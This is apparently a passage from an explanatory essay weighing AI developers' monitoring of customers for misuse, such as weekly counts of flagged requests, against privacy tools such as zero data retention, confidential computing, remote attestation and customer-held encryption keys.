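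Keeping counts raises the question of what zero data retention rules out. Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, notes in CBINEWS that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. Anthropic's zero data retention promise already allows some records. According to the company's help page, customers who turn on prompt caching let it temporarily store limited metadata and hashed versions of their prompts, which are fingerprints rather than readable text. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether a provider's promise not to keep data covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. A developer that kept weekly shares for years should say so in the contract, even if the existing wording allows it.

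### What do confidential computing and customer-held keys prevent?

Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while the computer is working on it. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that such an environment is designed to keep data from the company that runs the servers, even if the company has full administrative control of them. Apple and Meta already use this approach for some AI features.

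A customer also needs to know which software is running inside. In remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the software, and the customer's system releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version. In a drift monitor, the sealed software could decrypt the contractor's requests, classify them, add to the weekly counts and delete the text, so that only the counts would leave.

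OpenAI started testing a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). The service, still an early version, runs the model itself in isolation. 凤凰网 sees OpenAI and Anthropic moving from promising not to look at customers' data towards systems that prevent them from doing so.

That goes too far for a system that also monitors its customers, because the monitoring software has to read the text and report something. Whoever controls the software decides what it reports. An update could add a category for criticism of the police, or replace a severity level with a paragraph of summary. Attestation would show that the software had changed, but someone would still have to inspect the new version. If the classifier is a language model, inspection may not reveal what it will flag. The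 customer also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips, often with physical access to the machine.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these technologies can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals, where a customer may have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong.

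Customer-held keys are simpler and address a different problem, which is that stored requests can be stolen or obtained by court order. If only the contractor can decrypt its requests, a thief who copies them from the developer can't read them, and a court that orders the developer to hand them over gets little it can read. Such privacy promises can have exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material.

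The keys protect the contractor from the developer, but they don't protect J. Marsh, because the contractor is compiling the file on her and can read everything. The contractor could also make the evidence unreadable by withdrawing its key after an alarm. A developer can treat that as a reason to limit the contractor's access, but it still wouldn't know what the requests contained.

### Is the monitoring worth its cost?

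The best argument for monitoring is that not monitoring also puts privacy at risk. Without monitoring, forty people have files kept on them and nobody outside the city and its contractor finds out. The developer's software already reads every request to answer it and run per-request checks. Adding a hit to a weekly count exposes very little more and might reveal the change in week 4. A developer that refuses to count can't claim to be neutral, because it supplies the tool that writes the profiles.

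A system that can detect when thousands of organisations start asking about protest organisers can also detect when newspapers, trade unions and defence lawyers do. A government could get a list of those asking with one court order or the help of one cooperative company. The customers with the most power to harm people may also escape monitoring, as the Pentagon did when it used Claude on terms that kept its prompts from Anthropic. Deliberate abusers can switch to a model that anyone can download and run, whose use no developer monitors. Monitoring would then mainly burden ordinary firms, for a benefit that nobody has measured.

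These objections are much stronger against stored text than against counts. A few weekly numbers per deployer expose far less than thirty days of residents' complaints, and they cover the whole period. The choice of signals is still a danger, because a developer that counts requests naming private people could begin counting requests that mention a particular union. Publishing the list of signals would let deployers and campaigners object to a new one before the developer started using it, but deliberate abusers could also learn from the list what to avoid.
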